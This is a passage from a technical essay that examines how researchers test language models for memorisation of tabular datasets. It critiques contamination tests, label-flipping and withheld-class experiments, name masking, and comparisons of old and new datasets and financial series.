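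If ages range from 17 to 90, a 39-year-old becomes 68. The relations between columns keep their form but no longer make sense. The obfuscated variant renames the columns `f1`, `f2` and so on, replaces categories with codes such as `c0`, and drops the dataset's name from the prompt. It leaves the numbers in the features unchanged.

One baseline guesses at random and gets 20% right on average. The other two are programs that know how common each value is. They score an option $o$ by adding up the logarithms of its values' frequencies,

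$$S(o) = \sum_{(c,v) \in o} \log p(v \mid c)$$

where $p(v \mid c)$ is the frequency of value $v$ in column $c$. One program always picks the option with the highest score, and the other picks at random but favours high scores. Neither uses any relation between columns.

### When a model beats a guesser

To compare a model with a baseline, Silvestri and colleagues use McNemar's test, which is designed for two sets of answers to the same questions. Suppose a model gets 94 of 200 questions right (47%) and a random guesser gets 40. If their successes are unrelated, the counts would come out roughly like this:

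| | Guesser right | Guesser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 19 | 75 |
| Model wrong | 21 | 85 |

The test ignores the questions on which both were right or both were wrong. If the model were no better than the guesser, the remaining 96 questions should split about evenly. With $b$ for the questions only the model got right and $c$ for those only the guesser got right, the test statistic is

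$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(75-21)^2}{75+21} \approx 30.4$$

A value above 6.63 is significant at the 1% level, so this model is clearly better than guessing. If guessing were right exactly 20% of the time, a model would need about 63 correct answers to pass that threshold.

The guesser may be unlucky and score below 20%. Silvestri and colleagues mark Llama 70B's 24% on existence questions in the obfuscated variant of Adult as significantly above chance. That score is 48 out of 200, which would not be significant against a fixed rate of 20%, because pure guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Comparing the models with this fixed rate would avoid the problem.

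They count a model as contaminated with a dataset if it beats random guessing on the real variant. They report contamination on four of the eight public datasets. All six models in their registry tested positive on Adult and Titanic, five on a dataset of credit card defaults, and four on Iris. None tested positive on Diabetes or on the datasets of mushrooms, blood donors and gamma-ray telescope readings.

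### Common sense can also beat chance

The rule does not exclude zero-shot prediction. For example, one published completion question about Adult describes a married man from India with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week and earns more than $50,000. The options include three farm or fishing workers, an 82-year-old clerk, and a 39-year-old in a professional occupation, so someone who had never heard of the dataset would choose the professional.

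An example question about the Iris dataset hides the sepal length of a setosa, a species with small flowers, and offers 6.1, 5.1, 5.0, 6.8 and 7.0 centimetres. Anyone who knows roughly how large setosas are can rule out 6.1, 6.8 and 7.0 and has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two. Llama 70B, the best model on Iris, got 53% of the questions right.

A model can answer the published existence question without having stored the record, so the question is no stricter a test of memory. All five rows describe an 81-year-old widow with a bachelor's degree, and they give her education number as 8, 13, 8, 15 and 16. Only the second row has the right code for `Bachelors`, so a model that knows the code can pick that row.

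The scores on the altered tables strengthen the objection. These are Llama 70B's results on completion questions, in per cent:

| Dataset | Real | Like | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72 | 57 | 23 | 19 |
| Titanic | 57 | 54 | 12 | 28 |
| Credit card defaults | 39 | 23 | 32 | 68 |
| Iris | 53 | 25 | 12 | 17 |
| Diabetes | 18 | 18 | 14 | 42 |
| Synthetic | 18 | 20 | 17 | 13 |

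On Titanic, the model did almost as well on the like variant as on the real one. The like variant's rows are random combinations, so the model cannot have memorised them or inferred one column from another. Its 54% must come mostly from choosing common values. Silvestri and colleagues attribute this part of the score to knowledge of the dataset's marginal distributions, but general knowledge is enough to know which ages are common.

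The way the wrong options were built may make such choices easier. According to the 2025 version, the wrong values come from each column's marginal distribution. But in the question about the man from India, every option includes a capital loss of more than $1,400, although the great majority of people in Adult have none. If wrong options tend to contain rare values, a model can do well by picking the most ordinary option. In line with this, none of the six models did significantly better on Adult than the two programs that use only how common each value is.

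The existence scores look even less like memory of the people in the file. Llama 70B picked out the genuine row of Adult 52% of the time, and the "genuine" row of the like variant 49% of the time, although that row was made up. Qwen 7B did better on the made-up rows (46%) than on the real ones (30%).

Some scores also rose when the names were removed. On Diabetes, Llama 70B scored at chance on the real table and 42% on the obfuscated one, and on the credit data it went from 39% to 68%. Memory of the datasets is a poor explanation, since the real tables contained every cue in the obfuscated ones and more. The 2025 version suggests that models exploit regularities among the numbers in the credit data. That seems right, because the table includes each customer's bills for six consecutive months, and a missing bill is often close to those for the months before and after it.

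The conclusion about the credit data also depends on how many columns are hidden. When Silvestri and colleagues hid half the columns instead of a fifth, Qwen 32B's score on the real table fell from 81% to 28%. They point out that harder questions make contamination harder to detect, but hiding more columns would also lower the score of a model that fills in a missing bill from the ones next to it.

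### Grades of evidence

Silvestri and colleagues treat beating random guessing as the weakest of several grades of evidence. The evidence is stronger if the model also beats the two frequency programs. The altered tables help show what kind of knowledge the model used. On Iris, Llama 70B beat at least one of the frequency programs, and its score collapsed on all three altered tables.

Even this does not rule out general knowledge. A person who knows that setosas are small would also beat a program that ignores the species, and would also fail once the sizes were reversed or the species was renamed `c0`. The higher grades rule out knowledge of single columns and the ability to find patterns in meaningless numbers. Ruling out general knowledge would require a baseline that has it, such as a language model trained before the dataset existed. No such model is available for old datasets like Iris.

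A loose rule can still be reasonable. Silvestri and colleagues hold that contamination matters even when it does not raise a score, because it removes the guarantee that the test data are unseen. They recommend that researchers keep using the affected datasets but report the problem and soften their claims. If a positive result leads only to such a caution, a false alarm does little harm. But a researcher who wants to know why a model completed a row correctly needs a stricter test.

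### What the synthetic control settles

To check for false alarms, Silvestri and colleagues used a standard program to generate a table of 50,000 rows, with ten numerical columns, five categorical columns and a label. No model beat chance on this table, and scores on completion questions ranged from 10% to 18%.

The control rules out some mechanical faults. If the correct option had tended to appear in the same position, for example, the models could have beaten chance here too. But unlike Adult, the synthetic table is new to the models and its columns mean nothing. Either difference could explain the low scores, so we can't infer from them whether a model would beat chance on a new table about real people.

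A better control would be a meaningful dataset that appeared after the models' training cut-off. GPT-4's 78% on ACS Income, which it showed no sign of having memorised, suggests that models might well pass such a test. The negative result for mushrooms is some evidence that the rule does not flag every meaningful public table. But few people could guess the colour of a mushroom's stalk from its other features, so common sense would not help much there either.

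Silvestri and colleagues suggest calibrating the method by adding known datasets to a model's training data, but leave this to future work. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) does something similar with a large model built for tables. The researchers fine-tuned the model on chosen data, so they knew which rows it had seen. They then asked it multiple-choice questions with no useful examples in the prompt, so it had to rely on what it had stored. They used the model from before fine-tuning to measure how hard each question was without exposure to the chosen data.

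Moderate signs of memorisation appeared in 8 of 10 tasks. The best result was an AUC of 0.67, meaning a row from the fine-tuning data scored higher than an unseen row 67% of the time, against 50% by chance. The signs largely disappeared under realistic training conditions. Multiple-choice questions can therefore detect memorisation when the experimenter controls for difficulty, but they may have little power to detect it in a model trained in the ordinary way.

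### Why removing the names cannot single out memory

If the score falls after column names and categories are removed, that doesn't show that the model memorised the table, because all four explanations predict a fall. Memorised text is harder to recall when the table no longer matches the file. A model also can't apply what it learned from other census data, or about the labour market, to a column called `f7`. Even structure it learned from the same dataset is hard to use if it can't tell which column is which.

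The obfuscated variant is especially badly suited to isolating verbatim memory. It keeps exact numbers, such as a survey weight of 198654, which are the best cue for recalling a particular row, and removes the meaning that general knowledge depends on. The perturbed format of Bordt and colleagues changes the exact digits but keeps the meaning, so its results are easier to interpret.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, show how much removing names can affect a model's performance on data it has probably never seen. In a preliminary experiment for this paper on turning a language model's knowledge into decision trees, they asked four models to classify rows without any solved examples, first with the full description of the data and then with masked names. A feature such as `Glucose` became a column number, and the answers became `Class 0` and `Class 1`.

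The study included six fairly recent datasets to reduce the influence of memory. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the four models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5).

| Dataset | Origin | Original | Masked | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2018 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 4.1 |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 2022 | 79.1 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Paddy (rice farming) | Released by UCI in July 2025 | 36.0 | 33.0 | 3.0 |
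| Students (behaviour in online exams) | Released in July 2025 | 73.6 | 46.1 | 27.5 |
| Loan | Synthetic, 2025 | 65.3 | 45.0 | 20.3 |
| Personality | Synthetic, 2025 | 93.1 | 66.5 | 26.6 |

Masking lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 20 points on average over all 24. The average loss was 22 points on the two older datasets and 19 on the four from 2025. Qiu and colleagues conclude that memory of old benchmark records is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They add that masking cannot rule out memory, because it changes how much information the model has about what the data mean.

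The losses also exaggerate how much the models depend on knowledge of the subject. The prompt has no solved examples and the answers are renamed, so nothing indicates which class is which. A model could separate the two kinds of brain tumour perfectly and still get every answer wrong by swapping the labels. Three of the four models scored between 33% and 35% on the masked glioma data, well below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two classes. The statistical format of Bordt and colleagues avoids this problem because its twenty solved examples connect the renamed labels to the data.

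Kaggle published two of the new datasets, the loan and personality data, and it usually generates the synthetic tables for this series of competitions from an existing public dataset. The models cannot have memorised the generated rows, but they may have seen the original tables and learned their structure. The 93% on personality with full descriptions could therefore come from learned conditional structure, from transfer or from general knowledge of how introverts behave. Masking the names would lower the score in all three cases.

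## Prompts whose examples conflict with the dataset

The solved examples in a prompt usually match what the model learned in training, so a correct answer could come from either. Researchers can tell which one the model relies on by using examples that conflict with its training. Suppose a prompt shows rows from the Adult dataset with the labels swapped, so that high earners have `<=50K` and low earners have `>50K`. The model will give a new row the swapped label if it relies on the examples, or the original label if it relies on its training.

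Conflicting examples can show whether a label came from the prompt or from the model's parameters. However, when the model gives the original label, they don't show what kind of training was responsible, and they can't distinguish the four explanations from each other.

### Flipped labels

In the best-known early experiment, from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class from text tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They flipped the labels in the examples but not in the answer key, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%.

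OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when the examples in the prompt had correct labels and 22.5% when the labels were flipped. Assuming each answer followed either the examples or the labels' usual meaning, about 84% followed the examples. Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, fell to 31% with flipped labels. Small models' scores dropped only slightly, and PaLM versions further trained to follow instructions never fell below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that small models ignore flipped labels and that the ability to follow them emerges with size.

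Later experiments found a less sharp divide. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models with 7 to 70 billion parameters partly learned flipped labels, but remained less certain about them than about correct labels even when examples filled the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks.

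Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with up to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels from examples in the prompt. But with eight flipped examples, about half of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on film reviews matched the flipped labels. Only 6 to 8% would have matched if the model had answered as it did with correct examples, so the flipped examples clearly had an effect. The paper's main result, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is no evidence either way, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

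Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two influences separately. They wrote each prompt twice, once with natural labels, such as `animal` and `food`, and once with the two exchanged. For each version they computed the margin

$$M = \ln \frac{p(\text{label that fits the examples})}{p(\text{other label})}$$

which is positive if the model favours the examples' rule. The influence of the examples, $R$, and that of the words' meaning, $P$, are then

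$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2} \qquad\qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

The table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen3, with twelve examples in each prompt.

| Parameters | $M$, natural labels | $M$, flipped labels | $R$ (examples) | $P$ (meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
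| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the examples had about as much influence as the words' meaning, so the two cancelled out. Both influences grew with model size, but the examples' influence grew faster.

The largest model followed the flipped labels most often, even though its attachment to the original meaning was more than twice as strong as the smallest model's. Someone who only counted answers might wrongly conclude that its attachment was the weakest. Likewise, in a test of memorisation, a model that follows conflicting examples may still have memorised the original labels. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities could apply the same calculation to a table by writing each prompt with both the original and the swapped labels. $P$ would then measure everything the model had learned in training that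 favours the original labels.

### Withholding a class

Garnelo and Czarnecki used a different kind of conflict to check their datasets for memorisation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the labelled rows of every class except one and asked it to label the rows of the missing class. They scored its answers against the original labels.

The eight classical methods that Garnelo and Czarnecki used for comparison were certain to score zero, and did, because they can only return labels that occur in their training data. Besides its almost perfect results on breast cancer and iris, Claude recovered most of the original labels in Wine and in Banknote Authentication, a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki call this direct evidence of memorisation and dropped these four datasets from their main analysis. They dropped four others because no classical method could learn anything from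 them.

The result shows that Claude did not simply copy the label of the most similar examples. But a language model can write any number, including one not among the examples, so it can score above zero in ways that the classical methods cannot.

### Guessing the missing label

Claude may have noticed that the rows were unlike the examples and inferred that they belonged to a missing class. The prompt that Garnelo and Czarnecki print for their main benchmark, which they probably also used here, would make this easy because it numbers the labels from 0 and includes the sentence "True means class 1 and False means class 0".

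The breast cancer and banknote datasets have two classes each, so every example in the prompt had the same label, and the wording supplied the other one. A model could score 100% by writing that other label for every row, without using any information about tumours or banknotes. Iris and Wine have three classes, numbered 0 to 2. Withholding class 0 or 1 leaves a gap in the numbering that a model can fill, whereas withholding class 2 leaves no gap to suggest a third class. High scores with class 2 withheld would therefore be better evidence that the model recognised the data.

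Claude evidently doesn't give the missing label every time, since six other two-class datasets passed the check, including two that Garnelo and Czarnecki generated. However, the missing class is much harder to notice in the generated data, because the points are spread evenly over the same range and the label depends on a rule that combines all 32 columns. In the breast cancer and banknote data, the two classes look quite different. Claude may have guessed only where the difference was visible.

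Experiments suggest that small models don't usually guess a label that is missing from their examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters short descriptions of animals to label as dog, cat, bird or fish. Without examples, the models labelled 80 to 95% of the dogs correctly. After eight examples that all had the label `cat`, they labelled none of the dogs correctly. When the examples included cats, birds and fish but no dogs, one model still got almost none right, but the other two gave the missing label `dog` for 44% and 46% of the dogs. Liu did not test models nearly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which may be much more likely to notice that a label is missing.

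Liu's results also raise doubts about the test's power to detect memorisation. The models had learned what a dog was, but would have scored zero on a withheld-class test with `cat` as the only label. Similarly, Claude may have memorised some of the datasets that passed but followed the examples instead.

### Recognising the dataset

Claude could also have used knowledge of the subject. The iris prompt numbered the columns instead of naming them and gave the species as numbers, so botany alone would not be enough. But a model that has read many tutorials can easily recognise the measurements. If it also knows that setosas have small petals and that the usual codes are 0 for setosa, 1 for versicolor and 2 for virginica, it can label the flowers without having stored any rows. Under the definitions of Bordt and colleagues, that would be a mixture of knowledge and learning, not memorisation.

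General knowledge is a weaker explanation for the other datasets. Few people could say how the image statistics of a forged banknote differ from those of a real one, although a model could still guess the missing label. The Wine result is harder to explain without some exposure to the dataset, because the classes are three grape varieties from one Italian region, but it could still come from learned conditional structure.

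### Controls for the withheld-class test

Recoding the labels would separate recall from guessing. Suppose the prompt gives setosa the code 2 and versicolor the code 0, and leaves out virginica. Virginica flowers resemble versicolor more than setosa, so the possible sources of an answer would lead to these codes for a virginica flower:

| Source of the answer | Usual codes | New codes |
|---|---|---|
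| The most similar examples | 1 | 0 |
| A guess at the missing label | 2 | 1 |
| Recall of the original code | 2 | 2 |

Guessing and recall give the same answer with the usual codes, but all three sources give different answers with the new ones. An answer of 2 would be good evidence that the model recalled the original coding. An answer of 1 would be harder to interpret, because a model could identify a virginica and then infer that its new code must be the missing one.

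This would not show whether the model had memorised the rows or just knew the species and their codes. To find out, a researcher could measure new flowers of the same three species. If the model labelled them as well as the old ones, it would not need to have memorised the rows. Slightly changing the old measurements would be easier, but it would be a weaker test.

A researcher could measure guessing directly by using the same prompt with an unpublished dataset whose two classes are as easy to tell apart as those in the breast cancer data. Since the model could not have seen the dataset, it could label the withheld class correctly only by guessing or by using general knowledge, and the researcher could rule out general knowledge by choosing an obscure subject. Kossen and colleagues made such a dataset from private messages between two of them, to find out whether models can learn a new task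 from examples alone. All but one of the models they tested could tell the two writers apart better than chance.

### Hiding information about molecules

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to numbers in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*. They asked nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families to predict molecular properties. Each molecule appears in the prompt as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes its structure (`c1ccccc1` is benzene). The three datasets, all from before 2018, cover solubility in water, lipophilicity (how much a substance prefers fat to water) and atomisation energy (the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms).

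The test for verbatim memory used prompts that named the dataset and requested values but gave no examples. The models matched the first three digits of at most 0.33% of values on each of the three datasets, and 0.13% on a set of antiviral measurements from after the models' training cut-offs. In a check that this method could detect memory, the models matched 96% of atomic weights and 42% of boiling points listed on Wikipedia. The solubility predictions nevertheless had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true values. The models therefore predicted solubility well without reproducing the dataset's values, although they may have remembered some of them approximately.

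In the main experiment, Busch and colleagues gave the models 1,000 solved examples at each of six levels of blinding. At some levels, they reversed the order of the values and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100, so that the most soluble molecule had the lowest number. A remembered value would conflict with these examples. At other levels, they also hid the name of the property or replaced the characters of the SMILES strings with arbitrary ones. The last three columns show the correlation between the true values and the predictions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall.

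| Level | Name in the prompt | Values | Strings | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomisation energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The property | Original | Original | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2 | The property | Reversed | Original | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | Original | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 4 | "Molecular property" | Reversed | Original | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
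| 5 | "Sample property" | Original | Replaced | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 6 | "Sample property" | Reversed | Replaced | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The examples alone were almost enough to predict solubility. A simple regression on how often each character occurs in the string reached 0.89 with the same number of examples. For lipophilicity, that regression reached only 0.40, about the same as Gemini at the last two levels, so most of Gemini's advantage at level 1 came from what it had learned about chemistry in training. Eight of the nine models did worse on lipophilicity at level 6 than at level 1. The first test found no verbatim memory, so learned conditional structure, transfer and general knowledge are all better explanations for this loss than verbatim memory is.

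Reversing the values does not reliably stop a model from using what it has memorised. Busch and colleagues tried the six levels on the boiling points, with 30 examples in the prompt. The models matched the first three digits of 61% of the values at level 1 and 51% at level 3, so hiding the property's name made little difference. Reversing the values while keeping the name lowered the rate to 10%. A match then required the model to recall the boiling point and convert it to the new scale, which some of the stronger models could often do. The rate fell below 0.5% only when the researchers also replaced the characters in the strings. A strong model may be able to undo swapped labels in a table in the same way, so a swapped answer does not prove that the model remembered nothing.

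### When knowledge lowers accuracy

Busch and colleagues also found that adding examples could make predictions worse. When the prompt named the property and left the values unchanged, 60 examples gave a lower correlation than no examples in 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was higher with 1,000 examples than with 60 in 21 of the 27. They suggest that a few examples conflict with the model's prior knowledge without being enough to override it.

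The initial fall may also be due to a change in the instructions. Without examples, the prompt asked only for a number. With examples, it told the model to find similar molecules and take a weighted average of their values. With only 60 molecules, the closest ones may not be very similar, so this procedure could do worse than the model's own estimate even if the two did not conflict. Comparing 60 examples with 1,000 is fairer, but most methods improve with more data, as the model did here. Asking only for a number, both with and without examples, would show whether the examples themselves do any harm.

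Blinding helped most clearly with Gemini 2.5 Flash on atomisation energy, where the correlation rose from 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6. Busch and colleagues' explanation is that blinding suppressed misleading prior knowledge. But Flash may instead have had trouble with the original energies because they are large negative numbers, mostly between −500 and −2,500. GPT-5 also did much better once they were rescaled. Across all models and datasets, hiding only the property's name had no significant effect, though it should have helped if wrong ideas about the property were a common problem.

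## Comparing old datasets with ones released after training

A model cannot have memorised a dataset that first appeared after its training cut-off, or learned the dataset's structure from it. If the model does better on old datasets than on new ones, the difference may therefore come from memorisation or from structure learned in training. The comparison is a natural experiment because the release date determines which datasets the model could have seen.

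The main flaw in this comparison is that old and new datasets may differ in difficulty. Unlike an altered copy of an old table, a new dataset poses a different prediction problem. Iris is popular for teaching partly because its species are easy to tell apart, so even a model that had never seen it would probably do better on it than on most new datasets.

### GPT-4 against logistic regression

A researcher can allow for difficulty by comparing the model with a conventional method on each dataset. Bordt and colleagues report that GPT-4, with twenty solved examples in the prompt, beat logistic regression on three of five old datasets and on none of five new ones. Their own results support only two of the three, Titanic and Iris. Accuracy is in per cent:

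| Old dataset | GPT-4 | Logistic regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 79 | +17 |
| Iris | 99 | 97 | +2 |
| Wine | 96 | 98 | −2 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 78 | −4 |
| Adult | 81 | 86 | −5 |

GPT-4's average lead of 1.6 points comes entirely from the Titanic dataset. It trails by an average of 2.3 points on the other four, although it leads on Iris by only three flowers.

Bordt and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anything but memorisation explains the contrast between old and new datasets. They are surely right about Titanic, since GPT-4's score also fell when the names and digits changed. But GPT-4 trailed logistic regression on Adult, Diabetes and Wine, as it did on the new datasets, so the contrast is little evidence that memory helped on those three.

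Logistic regression is also an imperfect control because it can use all the training rows, while GPT-4 always gets twenty examples. The performance gap between them therefore depends partly on the size of the dataset.

### A new relative of Adult

ACS Income, built from a 2022 census survey to resemble Adult, has familiar columns but rows the models hadn't seen. GPT-4 predicted 78% of the incomes correctly, against 81% on Adult. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 also scored 78%, and Gemma 2 scored 77%. In tests of memorisation, GPT-4 completed none of 25 rows and filled in 2 of 25 missing occupations, which it could have guessed. Models can evidently predict incomes about this well without having memorised the rows, so most of GPT-4's score on Adult probably doesn't depend on memory either.

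We can't tell from this result whether GPT-4 used transfer or zero-shot prediction. It may have learned from Adult, or from earlier years of the same survey, since the method for building the dataset dates from 2021. It may also have relied on general knowledge about wages. Any of these would lead it to expect a high income for a married manager with a degree.

GPT-4's mistakes might be more informative than its score. Wages had risen since 1994, so a model that applied the relations in Adult unchanged would label too few people as high earners. A test for this bias would have to leave out the solved examples, because they show the model how common high incomes are now. The test could detect transfer from Adult but could not rule out transfer in general, because a model without this bias could still have learned from more recent census tables.

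### Correcting for difficulty with a second model

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) presents TabLens, a benchmark of 24 established datasets and eight published after October 2024. Five language models, including GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Qwen3, predicted labels without solved examples. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

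Every model did worse on the new datasets, including TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, which received 16 labelled rows from each dataset. TabPFN models learn mainly from artificial tables, so memory of real datasets should not affect their scores much. This makes TabPFN a reasonable control for dataset difficulty.

A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the control's change from the language model's change:

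$$D = (L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}}) - (C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L$ is the language model's average score and $C$ is the control's. If memory had raised the language model's scores on the old datasets, $D$ should be negative. Unfortunately, the paper contains two sets of averages, and they give opposite answers for GPT-4o-mini:

| Source of the averages | GPT-4o-mini, old to new | TabPFN, old to new | $D$ |
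|---|---|---|---|
| Summary table | 0.731 to 0.664 | 0.736 to 0.693 | −0.024 |
| Text and detailed tables | 0.728 to 0.664 | 0.772 to 0.695 | +0.013 |

The second set is probably right, because it is consistent with the averages in the text for all 32 datasets. Weighting its old and new scores by 24 and 8 gives the stated averages of 0.712 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.753 for TabPFN. The scores in the summary table give different averages. In the second set, $D$ is also positive for all three Qwen3 models, at 0.001 for the largest and about 0.02 for the other two.

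Grushina and colleagues conclude that the new datasets are simply harder, and the second set of figures fits that view. However, $D$ measures memory only if the language model and TabPFN would have lost the same amount without memory. That is a strong assumption, because different things make a dataset hard for each model. GPT-4o-mini was given no examples and had to rely on the column names and its knowledge of the subject, while TabPFN learned from 16 rows. One of the new datasets contains readings from industrial machines, where general knowledge may help little even if the pattern in the data is simple.

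The scoring may also hide some of the loss. When an AUC fell below 0.5, Grushina and colleagues replaced it with 1 minus the AUC, so a model got credit for ranking cases the wrong way round. A model with no skill would therefore average slightly more than 0.5. The replacement helps a language model most on datasets where it is close to guessing, and GPT-4o-mini scored below 0.57 on four of the eight new ones.

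### The TabLens leak probe

Grushina and colleagues also checked the 24 old datasets for memorisation. They first tested whether a model recognised each dataset. For the datasets this test flagged, they hid individual cells and compared how often the model filled them in correctly with how often random draws from the same column would. They called a dataset "likely leaked" if the model beat the random draws by more than 10 percentage points, and "suspicious" if by more than 5.

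The text reports two likely leaks among the 24 datasets, but the detailed results show only one. That one is Adult, where GPT-4o-mini reconstructed 53% of the requested cells, compared with 38.5% for the random draws. The other flagged dataset, which covers telephone company customers, was only suspicious. Qwen3-14B reconstructed 47% of its requested cells, compared with 41% for the random draws.

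Even the result for Adult is weak evidence that the model memorised rows, because a model can beat random draws just by using the general fact that husbands are men.

The negative results are not very reassuring either. On a breast cancer dataset, Qwen3-14B reconstructed 1% of the cells, where random draws would have got 38% right. A model that had never seen the dataset should do better than 1% by guessing, so Qwen3-14B probably misunderstood the task or answered in the wrong format. The probe could easily have missed memorised data in such cases. GPT-4o-mini was also asked to reconstruct cells from only three of the 24 datasets, because the first stage flagged no others for it.

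### What eight datasets can show

GPT-4o-mini's scores on the eight new datasets range from 0.52, for satisfaction with a health hotline, to 0.995, for telling giant stars from dwarf stars. With such a wide range, the average is very uncertain. The estimated drop in score from old to new datasets is 0.064, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.21 to a gain of about 0.08. Leaving out the star dataset would lower the average on the new datasets from 0.664 to 0.617.

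Subtracting TabPFN's score on each dataset should remove some of this variation. If the gap between the two models still has a standard deviation of 0.10 across datasets, comparing 24 old datasets with eight new ones would have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of 0.11. Detecting an extra loss of 0.05 with the same probability would take about 63 datasets in each group.

Averages can also hide memorisation of a few datasets. If memory raised a model's AUC by 0.25 on one of the 24 old datasets, the average would rise by only 0.01. An average over many datasets would have hidden the effect of memorisation on GPT-4's Titanic results, for example.

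GPT-4o-mini reached an AUC of 0.80 when predicting whether students in a survey published after its training cut-off mostly read academic books. If the survey was really new to the model, this one result is enough to show that a good score doesn't require memory of the dataset. But it can't show how much memory contributes to scores on old datasets.

### Financial series that cross the cut-off

A series of daily prices continues after a model's training ends, so researchers can pose the same problem before and after the cut-off. Bordt and colleagues did this with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021. They gave the models the values for 20 consecutive days and asked for the next one. The error for a year with $T$ daily values is

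$$E = \frac{1}{T-20}\sum_{t=20}^{T}\min\left(\frac{|\hat y_t-y_t|}{|y_t|},\; 0.02\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the true value and $\hat y_t$ the prediction. The cap of 2% keeps a few wild answers from dominating the average. These are the results for GPT-4, next to those of a rule that repeats the previous day's value:

| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Previous value, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
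| Netflix | 0.25% | 1.60% | 1.47% |
| MSCI World (global shares) | 0.30% | 1.03% | 0.92% |
| Dollar to euro | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.44% |
| Dollar to yuan | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.24% |

The NASDAQ result is the clearest evidence of memorisation in any old-versus-new comparison. With the index at 10,000, an error of 0.07% is seven points, and no forecaster could come that close day after day. On the 2022 data, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse than the simple rule on all five series. GPT-4 must therefore have memorised the 2020 values, since it showed no forecasting skill that could explain its accuracy on them.

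The years may still differ in difficulty, since markets are calmer in some years than in others, and the paper gives no results for the simple rule in 2020. A quiet year could account for part of the difference for the yuan. It can't explain the NASDAQ result, because 2020 included the crash at the start of the pandemic.

### How much economic data models have memorised

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested recall more directly. They asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving only the name of the series and the date, and compared its answers for dates before and after its October 2023 cut-off. In some tests they added recent values to the prompt. They also gave the model sets of about nine front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date.

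| Task | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Monthly change in US jobs, average error | 0.00% (from October 2014) | 97% |
| S&P 500 close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 close, given the previous two days | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Direction of the S&P 500, given the previous two days | 81% right | 54% right |
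| Exact date of the headlines | 47% right | 8% right |

The job figures are the strongest evidence. GPT-4o reproduced 108 consecutive monthly changes with an average error that rounds to zero. It was much less accurate on older figures, with an average error of 66% over the whole period from 1990.

When the prompt included no recent S&P 500 values, nearly all of GPT-4o's answers for dates after the cut-off were too low, as one would expect if it gave old levels for an index that had since risen. The increase in error from 0.61% to 16.87% therefore partly reflects how far the market moved. Once the prompt included the previous two days, the errors before and after the cut-off were similar, because yesterday's close is a good guess for today's. The direction of the change is harder to guess, so the 26-point gap there is good evidence of memory.

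The same problem affects the results for individual shares. GPT-4o's average error for Apple's month-end price before the cut-off fell from 36% to 6% when the prompt included the previous two months. With the same help, the error after the cut-off was only 4%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite this kind of improvement as a reason to treat any recall test as a lower bound on what the model has memorised. They are right that a failed test doesn't prove that memory is absent, but this is a poor example.

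GPT-4o got 8% of exact dates right for headlines from after its cut-off, which is far better than chance, although Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe these answers as essentially random guesses. Some headlines probably contain clues to their date, such as a mention of an election, or GPT-4o may have seen some text from after its official cut-off.

### Telling a model to forget

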